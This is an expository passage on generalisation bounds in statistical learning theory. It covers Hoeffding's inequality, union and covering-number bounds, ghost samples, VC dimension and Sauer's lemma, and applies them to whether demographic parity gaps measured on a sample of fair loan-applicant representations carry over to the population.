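# From finite to infinite function classes: generalisation bounds by covering numbers and Rademacher complexity, and their use for fair representations

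## Background: samples, finite classes and fair representations

In statistical learning theory, a generalisation bound is an upper limit on how far a model's average on a sample can lie from its average on the population the sample was drawn from. The limit holds with a stated probability, such as 95%, because a sample can, by chance, be very unrepresentative. People who train a model see only the sample, but the model will be used on other cases from the population. A generalisation bound justifies drawing conclusions about the population from the sample.

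The simplest bound of this kind applies to a finite list of candidate models. It grows very slowly with the length of the list. For a sample of 10,000, going from one candidate to a million roughly doubles the bound. But linear classifiers, neural networks and most other models in use come from infinite families, for which this bound gives no limit. Two standard remedies are covering numbers, which replace the infinite family with a finite set of representatives, and Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family can fit random noise.

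In fair representation learning, a model turns data about people into lists of numbers that others use to build predictors. The model's designers try to make these numbers similar across groups, such as men and women. They check this similarity on a sample too, but it is not obvious that the result carries over to the population the way an error rate does.

### Risk and empirical risk

Write $D$ for the population, a probability distribution over examples $z=(x,y)$, where $x$ describes a case and $y$ is the outcome to predict. A sample is a list $z_1,\dots,z_n$ of independent draws from $D$. A learning method looks at the sample and returns one function $h$ from a hypothesis class $H$, the set of all functions from which it chooses. A loss $\ell(h,z)$ between 0 and 1 records how badly $h$ does on the example $z$. For a yes-or-no classifier the usual choice is the zero-one loss, which is 1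 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of $h$ is its average loss on the population, and the empirical risk is its average loss on the sample:

$$L(h)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\,\ell(h,z),\qquad \hat L(h)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(h,z_i).$$

With the zero-one loss, the risk $L(h)$ and the empirical risk $\hat L(h)$ are both error rates. We can compute only the empirical risk, because $D$ is unknown. Most methods therefore look for a function with small empirical risk, which is called empirical risk minimisation. This can fail if the chosen function $h$ has a large generalisation gap, $L(h)-\hat L(h)$.

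That gap can be very large. In the lecture notes *Statistical Learning Theory*, Sutherland (2024) fits polynomials of increasing degree to a small noisy dataset whose true curve is a cubic. The degree-3 polynomial has a mean squared error of 0.23 on the training points and 0.34 on fresh points. At degree 14, the training error rounds to 0.00, but the error on fresh points is 778,473.

### One function, fixed in advance

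Suppose first that someone writes down $h$ before drawing the sample. Then the losses $\ell(h,z_1),\dots,\ell(h,z_n)$ are independent numbers in $[0,1]$ with mean $L(h)$, and $\hat L(h)$ is their average. The statistician Wassily Hoeffding, in *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables* (1963, reprinted 1994), bounded the chance that such an average strays from its mean. For every $t>0$,

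$$P\big(|\hat L(h)-L(h)|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

The proof is short, and the assumptions of everything that follows enter through it. Write $X_i$ for the losses, $\bar X$ for their average and $\mu$ for their mean. The first step is a lemma about a single variable $X$ in $[0,1]$ with mean $\mu$: for every real $\lambda$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda(X-\mu)}\le e^{\lambda^2/8}.$$

An exponential curve lies below its chord, so $e^{\lambda X}\le 1-X+Xe^{\lambda}$, and taking means gives $\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda X}\le 1-\mu+\mu e^{\lambda}$. Let $\psi(\lambda)$ be the logarithm of the right-hand side. Then $\psi(0)=0$, $\psi'(0)=\mu$ and $\psi''=\psi'(1-\psi')$, which is at most $1/4$ because $\psi'$ lies between 0 and 1. Taylor's theorem gives $\psi(\lambda)\le\lambda\mu+\lambda^2/8$, which proves the lemma.

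The second step uses Markov's inequality: a nonnegative variable reaches a level $c$ with probability at most its mean divided by $c$. Applied to $e^{\lambda(\bar X-\mu)}$ with $\lambda>0$, it gives

$$P(\bar X-\mu\ge t)\le e^{-\lambda t}\prod_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\,e^{(\lambda/n)(X_i-\mu)}\le \exp\Big(-\lambda t+\frac{\lambda^2}{8n}\Big).$$

The mean of the product equals the product of the means because the variables are independent. The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda=4nt$, where it equals $e^{-2nt^2}$. The same argument applied to $1-X_i$ bounds deviations in the other direction, and adding the two bounds gives the factor 2.

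Setting $2e^{-2nt^2}$ equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $t$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is at most $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$, where $\log$ is the natural logarithm. For $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 0.0136. If a lender tests one scoring rule, settled in advance, on 10,000 randomly drawn past loans and finds an error rate of 12%, the lender can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate lies between 10.6% and 13.4%.

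### A function chosen with the data

None of this applies to the function that a learning method returns. As Sutherland points out, that function depends on the whole sample, so its losses on $z_1$ and $z_2$ are no longer independent, and the product step in the proof is no longer valid.

The failure is not an artefact of the proof. Take 20 examples whose labels are fair coin flips, and a million classifiers that each guess independently at random. Every classifier has risk 1/2. Each labels all 20 examples correctly with probability $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, so the chance that at least one does so is about 61%. In that case, the classifier with the lowest empirical risk has empirical risk 0, although its risk is 1/2. For each classifier separately, Hoeffding's inequality still bounds the chance that it looks much better than it is, but choosing the lowest empirical risk selects the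 classifiers for which this has happened.

Nagler (2024), in lecture notes also titled *Statistical Learning Theory*, puts the point in terms of the law of large numbers: $\hat L(h)$ converges to $L(h)$ for every single $h$, and that is not enough. What one needs is uniform convergence, meaning that a single sample gives good averages for all functions in the class at once. If

$$\sup_{h\in H}|\hat L(h)-L(h)|\le\varepsilon,$$

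then the returned function has a gap of at most $\varepsilon$ however the method picked it, because it is one of the functions in $H$.

### The finite-class bound

For a finite class, one more fact is enough. The union bound is the observation that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities:

$$P(E_1\cup\dots\cup E_k)\le P(E_1)+\dots+P(E_k).$$

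The events need not be independent. Where they overlap, the sum merely counts the overlap more than once.

The finite-class bound is then as follows. Let $H$ be finite and let the loss lie in $[0,1]$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample, every $h\in H$ satisfies

$$|\hat L(h)-L(h)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|H|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Lei, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Topics in Statistical Learning Theory*, prove the bound as follows. For each $h$, let $E_h$ be the event that its gap is at least $t$. Hoeffding's inequality gives $P(E_h)\le 2e^{-2nt^2}$, since each $h$ was fixed before the sample was drawn. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of these events happens is at most $|H|\cdot 2e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the stated bound.

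With a million classifiers, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, $2|H|/\delta$ is 40 million, its logarithm is 17.5, and the bound is $\sqrt{17.5/20{,}000}\approx 0.030$. So with 95% probability, all million sample error rates are simultaneously within three percentage points of their true values. The bound for a single classifier was 0.0136. Enlarging the class from a million functions to a trillion raises the bound only from 0.030 to 0.040. The bound is more sensitive to the sample size. Halving it requires four times as many examples, and reducing it to 0.01 for the million classifiers requires about 87,500.

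The bound grows slowly in $|H|$ because of the exponential in Hoeffding's inequality. Chebyshev's inequality uses only the variance and bounds the gap of one function by $1/(2\sqrt{n\delta})$. This is tolerable for one classifier, but the union bound divides the failure probability equally among the million classifiers. Each then gets $0.05/1{,}000{,}000$, for which Chebyshev's inequality bounds the gap by 22.4, even though the gap can never exceed 1.

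Uniform convergence also limits how much is lost by minimising the wrong quantity. Let $\hat h$ minimise the empirical risk and let $h^*$ minimise the risk, and suppose that all gaps are at most $\varepsilon$. Then

$$L(\hat h)-L(h^*)=\big[L(\hat h)-\hat L(\hat h)\big]+\big[\hat L(\hat h)-\hat L(h^*)\big]+\big[\hat L(h^*)-L(h^*)\big]\le 2\varepsilon,$$

because the middle bracket is at most zero. In the example, the classifier with the best sample score is at most 0.059 worse than the best classifier on the list. This does not make either of them good. If every function in $H$ is a poor predictor, the bound certifies that the sample shows as much.

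### What the bound assumes

The bound requires no assumption about the shape of $D$ or how the learning method searches $H$, but it depends on three conditions.

The draws must be independent and come from the population of interest. If a sample contains several loans to the same household, the draws are not independent, so the product step fails and the sample in effect has fewer than $n$ observations. The loss must also be bounded. If it ranges over $[a,b]$ instead of $[0,1]$, the bound grows by the factor $b-a$, and if it is unbounded, the lemma fails. Nagler notes that the squared error is bounded only when the data are, and that a weaker condition on the tails of the loss can replace boundedness.

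In practice, the easiest condition to violate is that $H$ must be fixed before the data are seen. The number $|H|$ has to count everything that the method could have returned on any sample. If an analyst tries a thousand classifiers and designs another thousand after seeing the scores, the class includes every second batch that other scores would have prompted, not just the two thousand classifiers tried. Recent work handles this kind of adaptivity by measuring dependence on the data directly. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund, 2026) starts from a standard result of this type. For a loss in $[0,1]$, it bounds the size of the expected gap of the returned model by $\sqrt{I/(2n)}$, where $I$ is the mutual information between the model and the sample, or how much knowing one reveals about the other.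 For a finite class, $I$ is at most $\log|H|$, which recovers the finite-class bound without its $\delta$ term, but only for the gap averaged over samples.

### Why the bound is empty for infinite classes

A linear classifier outputs yes when a weighted sum of the features reaches a threshold, $w\cdot x\ge b$. The weights and the threshold can be any real numbers, so there are infinitely many such classifiers, even with a single feature. The sum of the failure probabilities in the proof is then infinite for every $t$, and so is the bound. A bound is vacuous if it is at least as large as the largest value the quantity can take, so this one is vacuous because the gap cannot exceed 1.

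In practice every class is finite, since a computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits. Sutherland calculates how many examples the finite-class argument would then need for a 100-megabyte network. Such a network has 800 million bits, so $\log|H|$ is about 555 million, and the argument needs about 28 billion examples to show, with a probability of only 50%, that empirical risk minimisation comes within 20 percentage points of the best such network. The argument works better for a small linear classifier, but the bound depends on how precisely the parameters are stored. With ten features and a threshold, in 32-bit numbers, the class has at most $2^{352}$ members, and the bound is 0.11 for $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$. Storing the same eleven numbers in 64 bits raises the bound to 0.16, although the extra digits would hardly change any prediction.

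The union bound counts every function as a separate risk of failure. If one weight changes by 0.00001, the new classifier gets its own share of $\delta$, although it errs on almost exactly the same examples as the old one. Covering arguments avoid this waste by letting one function stand for all its near neighbours.

A vacuous bound is also no evidence that the gaps are large. For example, the functions that return yes when a number $x$ is at most a threshold $t$ form an infinite class, with one function for each real $t$. The Glivenko–Cantelli theorem of 1933 still guarantees that one large sample estimates the averages of all these functions accurately at once. *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2026) uses this class as its classical example of uniform convergence. The class of all functions is the opposite extreme. It contains a lookup table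 for every possible sample, with empirical risk 0. When the labels are coin flips and inputs seldom repeat, the risk of that table stays near 1/2 at any sample size. Both classes are infinite, so the number of functions cannot explain the difference.

### Encoders, heads and the demographic parity gap

Suppose that a credit bureau holds the income, debts and repayment history of every loan applicant. It runs each applicant's record $x$ through an encoder, a function $h$ that outputs a feature vector $h(x)$, called the representation. Here the vector has two numbers, one reflecting mostly income and the other mostly repayment history. Lenders receive the representation instead of the raw record and build their own predictors on it. Such a predictor, called a head, is a function $g$ of the representation, so the decision about an applicant is $g(h(x))$. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair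 Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, describe this as a division of labour between a data producer and data consumers, and name loan underwriting among the fields where bias does the most harm. The division is attractive because the producer can address fairness once, for consumers whose purposes it does not know.

Fairness here is relative to a sensitive attribute $S$, the group membership that should not drive decisions. Let $S=0$ for applicants aged 40 or over and $S=1$ for younger ones. The demographic parity gap is the absolute difference between the average predictions for the two groups:

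$$\Delta(g\circ h)=\Big|\,\mathbb{E}[g(h(X))\mid S=0]-\mathbb{E}[g(h(X))\mid S=1]\,\Big|.$$

For yes-or-no decisions, the demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' approval rates. In a hypothetical sample of 120 older and 80 younger applicants, one lender puts a threshold on the income number and approves 72 older and 36 younger applicants. The rates are 60% and 45%, so the sample gap is 0.15. A second lender puts a threshold on the repayment number and approves 60 older and 40 younger applicants. Both rates are 50%, so the gap is 0. The lenders use the same representation but have different gaps, so the gap depends on the head as well as the encoder.

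To promise something about all lenders, the bureau has to examine the representation itself. If $h(X)$ has the same distribution in both groups, then so does anything computed from it alone, and the gap is 0 for every head that does not also take $S$ as input. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) state this as a proposition in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, and add that the gap measured on a finite sample may still differ from zero. The two distributions can rarely be made exactly equal, so fair representation learning methods train the encoder to keep some measure of the difference between them small. A common measure is an integral probability metric, which is the largest difference between the two groups' average values of any function in a chosen set of test functions.

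Demographic parity is a contested goal because it takes no account of who would repay. If 80% of older applicants and 60% of younger ones would repay, the two groups' error rates under any rule with equal approval rates add up to at least 0.20, by an inequality that Parikh and colleagues take from earlier work. On Adult, a standard dataset of census incomes, they forced the representation to be nearly alike across groups. The parity gap fell from 0.40 to 0.04, but a measure of how far the groups' error rates differ rose from 0.28 to 0.40. They conclude that this kind of invariance is neither desirable nor sufficient for fairness. Their argument concerns which quantity to make small. Any choice of criterion leaves the separate question of whether a small value on the sample implies a small value in the population.

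There is good reason to doubt that it does so automatically. The bureau chooses its encoder because it looks fair on the sample, and the same kind of selection produced the worthless classifier with a perfect score. Luo and colleagues criticise earlier methods for this, because their limits on unfairness come from the training data and overfitting can make them too low. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, observed the effect on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in the United States, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They trained networks by plain empirical risk minimisation and with three techniques that penalise unfairness. In every case the parity gap was larger on new data than on the training data, most clearly when training data were scarce. With some of the fairness techniques, the difference between the two gaps was twice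 as large as with plain training.

The mathematics also differs. Hoeffding's inequality applies to averages with one term per example, such as the empirical risk, but a parity gap does not have this form. As Laakom and colleagues stress, no single person has a parity gap, because it compares two averages, and the number of people in each depends on the sample drawn. Zamani and colleagues therefore treat the generalisation of the risk and that of a measured parity gap as two problems, with separate theorems. They also warn that limiting what a model reveals about the sensitive attribute does not by itself make the parity gap on the sample a reliable guide to the population.

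Let $H$ now be a class of encoders. Let $F(h)$ be the unfairness, measured on the population, of the representation that $h$ produces, and let $\hat F(h)$ be the same measure on the sample. For the risk, a single bound on $|\hat L(h)-L(h)|$ holds simultaneously for all $h\in H$, and its size depends on how rich $H$ is. The question is whether $|\hat F(h)-F(h)|$ satisfies the same bound, only a weaker one, or none at all, and which features of $F$ determine this.

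## Covering numbers: replacing an infinite class by a finite one

In a covering argument, we choose a finite list of functions such that every function in the class is close to one on the list. We then apply the finite-class bound to the list and add a small term for the distance between each function and its representative.

### Covers and covering numbers

The risk is an average of losses, so closeness here means closeness of losses. Each $h\in H$ gives a function $z\mapsto\ell(h,z)$ with values in $[0,1]$. The sup-norm distance between two functions $f$ and $g$ is their largest difference at any example:

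$$\|f-g\|_\infty=\sup_z|f(z)-g(z)|.$$

An $\alpha$-cover of $H$ is a finite set of functions $g_1,\dots,g_N$ with values in $[0,1]$ such that, for every $h\in H$, at least one $g_j$ satisfies $\|\ell(h,\cdot)-g_j\|_\infty\le\alpha$. The covering number $N(\alpha)$ is the size of the smallest $\alpha$-cover, or infinity if no $\alpha$-cover exists. The number $\alpha$ is the scale of the cover, and a smaller $\alpha$ requires at least as many functions.

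In an internal cover, every $g_j$ is itself the loss of some function in $H$. An external cover may use any functions. *Infinite H with Covering Numbers* (Sutherland, 2025) uses intervals to show that the smallest covers of each kind can differ in size. The point 0 lies within distance 1 of every number in $[-1,1]$. If 0 is removed from the interval, it is still an external cover of the rest, but no single remaining number lies within distance 1 of all the others, so removing a member of a set can increase the size of the internal cover it needs. Any external cover at scale $\alpha$ can be turned into an internal cover at scale $2\alpha$ that is no larger, by replacing each centre with a member of the class within $\alpha$ of it and dropping centres that have no such member. Below, $N(\alpha)$ allows external covers.

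The choice of distance matters much more. The sup-norm compares two functions on every possible example, including examples that never occur. A weaker distance compares them only at $n$ given points. *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest difference over these points. *Uniform and Empirical Covering Numbers* (Kakade) also considers the average difference, which for two classifiers is the share of points on which they disagree. Any sup-norm cover is also a cover in these weaker distances, so the smallest cover on a sample is never larger than the smallest sup-norm cover, and it can be finite when the sup-norm cover is infinite. But the proof is simpler with the sup-norm.

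### The one-scale bound

Let the loss lie in $[0,1]$ and fix a scale $\alpha>0$ with $N(\alpha)$ finite. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample, every $h\in H$ satisfies

$$|\hat L(h)-L(h)|\le 2\alpha+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2N(\alpha)/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For the proof, choose a smallest $\alpha$-cover before drawing the sample. It is a finite list of functions with values in $[0,1]$, so the finite-class bound applies to it. Write $L(g)$ and $\hat L(g)$ for the population and sample averages of a function $g$ on the list. With probability at least $1-\delta$, these two averages differ by at most the square-root term for all $N(\alpha)$ functions at once. Now take any $h\in H$ and let $g$ be a function on the list within $\alpha$ of its loss. Then

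$$|\hat L(h)-L(h)|\le|\hat L(h)-\hat L(g)|+|\hat L(g)-L(g)|+|L(g)-L(h)|.$$

The losses of $h$ and the values of $g$ differ by at most $\alpha$ at every example, so their averages also differ by at most $\alpha$, both on any sample and in the population. The first and third terms therefore add at most $2\alpha$ to the bound and nothing to the probability that it fails. Only the second term needs a probabilistic argument, and because that argument involves only finitely many functions $g$, the bound holds for the whole infinite class.

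### Covering a ball of parameters

The bound is useful only with an estimate of $N(\alpha)$. Suppose that $d$ real parameters, collected in a vector $w$ of length at most $B$, determine each function in $H$. Suppose also that the loss is $L$-Lipschitz in the parameters, which means that for every example $z$

$$|\ell(w,z)-\ell(w',z)|\le L\,\|w-w'\|.$$

Here $L$ without an argument is a constant, while $L(h)$ remains the risk. Under this condition,

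$$N(\alpha)\le\Big(1+\frac{2BL}{\alpha}\Big)^d.$$

By the Lipschitz condition, parameter vectors within $\eta=\alpha/L$ of each other have losses that differ by at most $\alpha$. It is therefore enough to cover the ball of radius $B$ at scale $\eta$, and Sutherland does this by comparing volumes. We pick points in the ball one after another, each more than $\eta$ away from all earlier ones, until no more can be added. Every point of the ball is then within $\eta$ of a chosen point, so the chosen points form a cover. Balls of radius $\eta/2$ around the chosen points do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius $B+\eta/2$. Volume in $d$ dimensions is proportional to the $d$-th power of the radius, so $K$ chosen points satisfy $K(\eta/2)^d\le(B+\eta/2)^d$, which rearranges to $K\le(1+2B/\eta)^d$.

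The count is exponential in $d$, and no choice of points avoids this. Balls of radius $\eta$ can cover the large ball only if their volumes add up to at least its volume, which takes at least $(B/\eta)^d$ of them. But the bound depends only on the logarithm of the covering number, and this logarithm is linear in $d$.

Suppose a lender predicts the probability of repayment from 100 features as $p=1/(1+e^{-w\cdot x})$. The loss is $|y-p|$, where $y$ is 1 for a repaid loan and 0 otherwise. The slope of $p$ as a function of $w\cdot x$ is at most $1/4$, and changing the weights from $w$ to $w'$ changes $w\cdot x$ by at most $\|x\|\,\|w-w'\|$. If every record $x$ has length at most 4, the loss is therefore 1-Lipschitz in the weights. If the weight vectors also have length at most 10, then $d=100$ and $BL=10$.

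With $\alpha=0.01$, a sample of 1,000,000 loans and $\delta=0.05$, the covering number is at most $2001^{100}$, about $10^{330}$, but its logarithm is only 760. The square-root term is $\sqrt{(760+3.7)/2{,}000{,}000}\approx0.0195$, and adding $2\alpha=0.02$ gives a bound of about 0.04. So with 95% probability, the sample loss of every forecaster in the infinite class is within about 0.04 of its population loss.

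### Choosing the scale

A coarser cover needs fewer functions but approximates the class less accurately. The covering number in the one-scale bound depends on the class and not on the data, so an analyst may compute the bound for many values of $\alpha$ in advance and use the smallest bound. The values for the lending example are as follows.

| Scale $\alpha$ | Upper limit on $\log N(\alpha)$ | $2\alpha$ | Square-root term | Bound |
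|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 530 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.216 |
| 0.01 | 760 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| 0.001 | 990 | 0.002 | 0.022 | 0.024 |
| 0.0001 | 1,221 | 0.0002 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 0.000001 | 1,681 | 0.000002 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

Choosing too large a scale $\alpha$ loosens the bound much more than choosing one that is too small. At $\alpha=0.1$ the approximation term alone is 0.2, while a scale a thousand times finer than the best one in the table raises the bound only from 0.024 to 0.029. Sutherland finds no closed formula for the best scale and sets $\alpha$ to a multiple of $1/\sqrt n$. Below that level the approximation term is already no larger than the ordinary sampling error, while the logarithm keeps growing. With this choice the bound is of order $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$. Using covers at many scales at once removes the factor $\log n$.

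Sutherland's own example is logistic regression, where the loss is $\log(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$ with labels $y=\pm1$. If weights have length at most $B$ and records length at most $C$, this loss ranges over an interval of width exactly $BC$, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ every $h$ satisfies

$$L(h)-\hat L(h)\le\frac{BC}{\sqrt{2n}}\Big(1+\sqrt{\log\tfrac1\delta+\tfrac d2\log(72n)}\Big).$$

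For $BC=10$ and the same $d$, $n$ and $\delta$ as before, the right-hand side is 0.22. Dividing by the width of the loss gives 0.022, in line with the table.

Unlike a count of stored parameter values, these bounds also do not depend on how precisely a computer stores the weights. But they require the number of parameters to be finite. In a space with infinitely many coordinates, the vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere all have length 1 and are $\sqrt2$ apart. No ball of radius 0.7 contains two of them, so finitely many balls of that radius cannot cover the unit ball.

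### When close parameters do not give close functions

The argument above assumes that the losses of any two hypotheses $h$ and $h'$ differ by at most a fixed multiple of $d(h,h')$ at every input and every label. *Generalization bounds using covering number* (2019), a course handout, states this assumption separately. It is easy to check for a smooth loss but false for classifiers with yes-or-no outputs.

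The class of threshold functions, with $h_t(x)=1$ for $x\le t$ and $h_t(x)=0$ for $x>t$, has an infinite sup-norm covering number for every $\alpha<1/2$. If $t<t'$, then $h_t(x)=0$ and $h_{t'}(x)=1$ whenever $t<x\le t'$, so their sup-norm distance is 1, however close $t$ and $t'$ are. No single function can be within $\alpha<1/2$ of both, because their distance would then be at most $2\alpha<1$. Each threshold function therefore needs its own representative in the cover. For $\alpha\ge1/2$ the constant function $1/2$ covers the whole class, but then $2\alpha\ge1$ and the bound is vacuous.

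Yet thresholds do obey uniform convergence, by the Glivenko–Cantelli theorem, so the problem is the sup-norm. Nearby thresholds disagree only on the few cases that fall between them, so they are close when distance is measured by the average difference in the population. In general, though, a small cover in this distance does not guarantee uniform convergence, because functions that are close in the population can be far apart on the sample. Take all functions that equal 1 on some finite set of real numbers and 0 elsewhere, and let $D$ be a continuous distribution. Every such function has population average 0 and lies at average distance 0 from the constant 0, so a single function covers the class at every scale. But for any sample, the class contains a function equal to 1 at exactly the sample points. Its sample average is 1, so its gap is 1.

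Thresholds avoid this problem because they are ordered. For a continuous $D$, suppose 99 cut points divide the line so that 1% of the population lies between neighbours and beyond each end. With $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the finite-class bound shows that the sample share below each cut point is within 0.0204 of the population share. For any other threshold $t$, the sample share below $t$ is at most the sample share below the next cut point, which is at most 0.0304 above the population share below $t$. The previous cut point gives the matching lower limit. A list of such lower and upper limits is a bracketing cover. Kakade notes that a classification class can have a finite bracketing cover without having a finite sup-norm cover. This proof needs brackets, though, and not every class has convenient ones.

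### The growth function and the ghost sample

A more general method counts the different labellings that the functions produce on finitely many points. On $n$ distinct points of the line, a threshold function labels the $k$ smallest "yes" and the rest "no", for some $k$ between 0 and $n$. So the infinitely many thresholds produce only $n+1$ different labellings. For 10,000 points, that is 10,001 labellings out of $2^{10{,}000}$ possible ones. The growth function $\Gamma_H(n)$ is the largest number of different labellings that the classifiers in $H$ produce on any $n$ points.

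The proof of the finite-class bound does not allow us to replace $|H|$ with $\Gamma_H(n)$. Hoeffding's inequality needs functions chosen in advance, but choosing one classifier for each labelling requires looking at the sample. Also, two classifiers that agree on the whole sample may disagree elsewhere and have different risks, so bounding the risk of one does not bound the risk of the other.

A ghost sample removes both obstacles. It is a second sample $z_1',\dots,z_n'$, independent of the first, which nobody collects and which appears only in the proof. Write $\hat L'(h)$ for the average loss on it. Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi (2004), in *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*, show that whenever $nt^2\ge2$,

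$$P\Big(\sup_{h\in H}\big[L(h)-\hat L(h)\big]\ge t\Big)\le2\,P\Big(\sup_{h\in H}\big[\hat L'(h)-\hat L(h)\big]\ge\tfrac t2\Big).$$

To see this, suppose that some $h$ has a gap of at least $t$ on the real sample. The choice of $h$ depends on the real sample but not on the ghost sample, so Chebyshev's inequality applies to the average of $h$ on the ghost sample. That average falls $t/2$ or more below $L(h)$ with probability at most $1/(nt^2)\le1/2$. So when such an $h$ exists, its two sample averages differ by at least $t/2$ with probability at least $1/2$.

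The risk, which depends on the whole population, has now disappeared from the right-hand side. What remains depends only on the classifiers' behaviour at $2n$ points, where at most $\Gamma_H(2n)$ labellings are possible. Fix these $2n$ points and group them into pairs $(z_i,z_i')$. Both members of a pair come from $D$ independently, so tossing a fair coin to decide which belongs to the real sample changes no probability. Once the points are fixed, so is the list of labellings, and only the coins are random. For each labelling, $\hat L'-\hat L$ is an average of $n$ independent terms with mean 0 and values in $[-1,1]$. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that it reaches $t/2$ by $e^{-nt^2/8}$, and the union bound adds this up over the labellings. Setting $2\,\Gamma_H(2n)\,e^{-nt^2/8}=\delta$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h\in H$ satisfies

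$$L(h)-\hat L(h)\le2\sqrt{\frac{2\big(\log\Gamma_H(2n)+\log(2/\delta)\big)}{n}}.$$

For thresholds with $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, $\Gamma_H(20{,}000)$ is 20,001 and the bound is 0.10. For a fixed list of 20,001 classifiers, the bound would be 0.026. The ghost sample argument gives a bound about four times as large here, but it applies to an infinite class.

For real-valued losses there may be infinitely many patterns even on $2n$ points, so we need covers again. Aiyer and colleagues explain that covering numbers measured on the sample replace the count of labellings. Let $N$ be the largest covering number at scale $\alpha$ on any $2n$ points, using the largest difference over the points as the distance. Replacing each $h$ by its representative changes $\hat L'(h)-\hat L(h)$ by at most $2\alpha$, and the same steps give the bound $4\alpha+2\sqrt{2\log(2N/\delta)/n}$. The ghost sample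 is again essential because a representative close to $h$ on the real sample alone could be far from it everywhere else.

### VC dimension and Sauer's lemma

Counting labellings directly is easy for thresholds but hard for most classes. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, Soviet mathematicians who developed this theory from the 1960s, found that the count can be bounded using a single number, the VC dimension. A class shatters a set of points if it produces every possible labelling of them. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters, or infinity if the class shatters arbitrarily large sets.

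Thresholds have VC dimension 1. A threshold can give a single point either label, but for two points $a<b$ no threshold answers yes on $b$ and no on $a$. In lecture notes from 2024, Sutherland shows that classifiers that answer yes inside a circle in the plane have VC dimension 3, and that linear classifiers with $d$ features and a threshold have VC dimension $d+1$.

VC dimension does not always match the number of parameters, though the last result might suggest that it does. Bousquet and colleagues give the counterexample $\operatorname{sgn}(\sin(tx))$, a class with one parameter $t$ and infinite VC dimension. To shatter the points $x_i=10^{-i}$ for $i=1,\dots,k$, set $b_i=0$ for each point labelled $+1$ and $b_i=1$ for each point labelled $-1$, and let $t=\pi(1+\sum_j b_j10^j)$. In the product $tx_i$, the terms with $j>i$ contribute multiples of $10\pi$, which do not affect the sine. The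 term with $j=i$ contributes $b_i\pi$, and the terms with $j<i$ and the leading 1 add a positive amount below $\pi/5$. So the sine is positive if $b_i=0$ and negative if $b_i=1$. Tiny changes in the input can flip the label because $t$ can be very large.

Sauer's lemma states that if $H$ has finite VC dimension $v$, then for all $n\ge v$

$$\Gamma_H(n)\le\sum_{i=0}^{v}\binom ni\le\Big(\frac{en}{v}\Big)^v.$$

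The growth function doubles with each additional point up to $v$ points. Beyond $v$ it grows no faster than a polynomial, so no growth rate between polynomial and exponential is possible. For thresholds, with $v=1$, the sum is $1+n$, exactly the number of labellings.

Sutherland proves the lemma from Pajor's result that, on any finite set of points, a class produces at most as many labellings as it shatters subsets, counting the empty subset as shattered. Pajor's result is proved by induction on the number of labellings. If there is only one labelling, the empty subset is enough. Otherwise some point $x$ receives both labels, and $H$ splits into the classifiers that label $x$ yes and those that label it no. The two parts have no labelling in common, and each has fewer labellings than $H$, so by induction each shatters at least as many subsets as it has labellings. Adding the two counts counts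 a subset $T$ twice if both parts shatter it. In that case $H$ also shatters $T$ together with $x$, which neither part does, because within each part $x$ has only one label. Each subset counted twice therefore has its own additional shattered subset to make up for it, so $H$ shatters at least as many subsets as it has labellings. Since $H$ shatters no set of more than $v$ points, the number of labellings is at most the number of subsets with at most $v$ points, which is the sum in the lemma.

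The lemma and the ghost-sample bound together limit the gap of every classifier to order $\sqrt{v\log n/n}$, for any distribution $D$. A linear classifier with ten features and a threshold has $v=11$. For $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 0.28. This is looser than the 0.11 obtained by counting 32-bit parameters, but it holds for arbitrary real weights. With a million examples, the bound falls to 0.034.

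VC dimension also bounds covering numbers. Bousquet and colleagues quote a lemma of Haussler that, for a class of VC dimension $v$ and a sample of any size, at most $Cv(4e)^v\varepsilon^{-v}$ classifiers are enough for every member of the class to disagree with one of them on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the sample, where $C$ is a constant. The covering number of a ball in $v$-dimensional parameter space also grows as $\varepsilon^{-v}$. In this sense, a class of VC dimension $v$ is about as large as a smooth class with $v$ parameters, even though its sup-norm covering number may be infinite.

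### A finite-class theorem that did not extend by itself

The gap between close parameters and close classifiers still causes trouble in current research. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, study classifiers with outputs $\pm1$ and ask whether very large classes can generalise if their members are stable. They define the class stability of a classifier as the average distance from an input to the nearest input with the opposite label. Their first theorem concerns a finite class with $\log|H|\ge n$, where the ordinary finite-class bound is of little use. It assumes isoperimetry, a condition under which every smooth function of the input stays close to its mean, more tightly the more features $q$ there are. Let $s$ be a lower limit on the class stability of all members. Under mild regularity conditions, the theorem bounds the class's ability to fit random labels,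 which in turn bounds the generalisation gap, by a constant times

$$\max\Big\{\frac1{\sqrt n},\ \frac1s\sqrt{\frac{c\log|H|}{nq}},\ 2e^{-qs^2/(8c)}\Big\},$$

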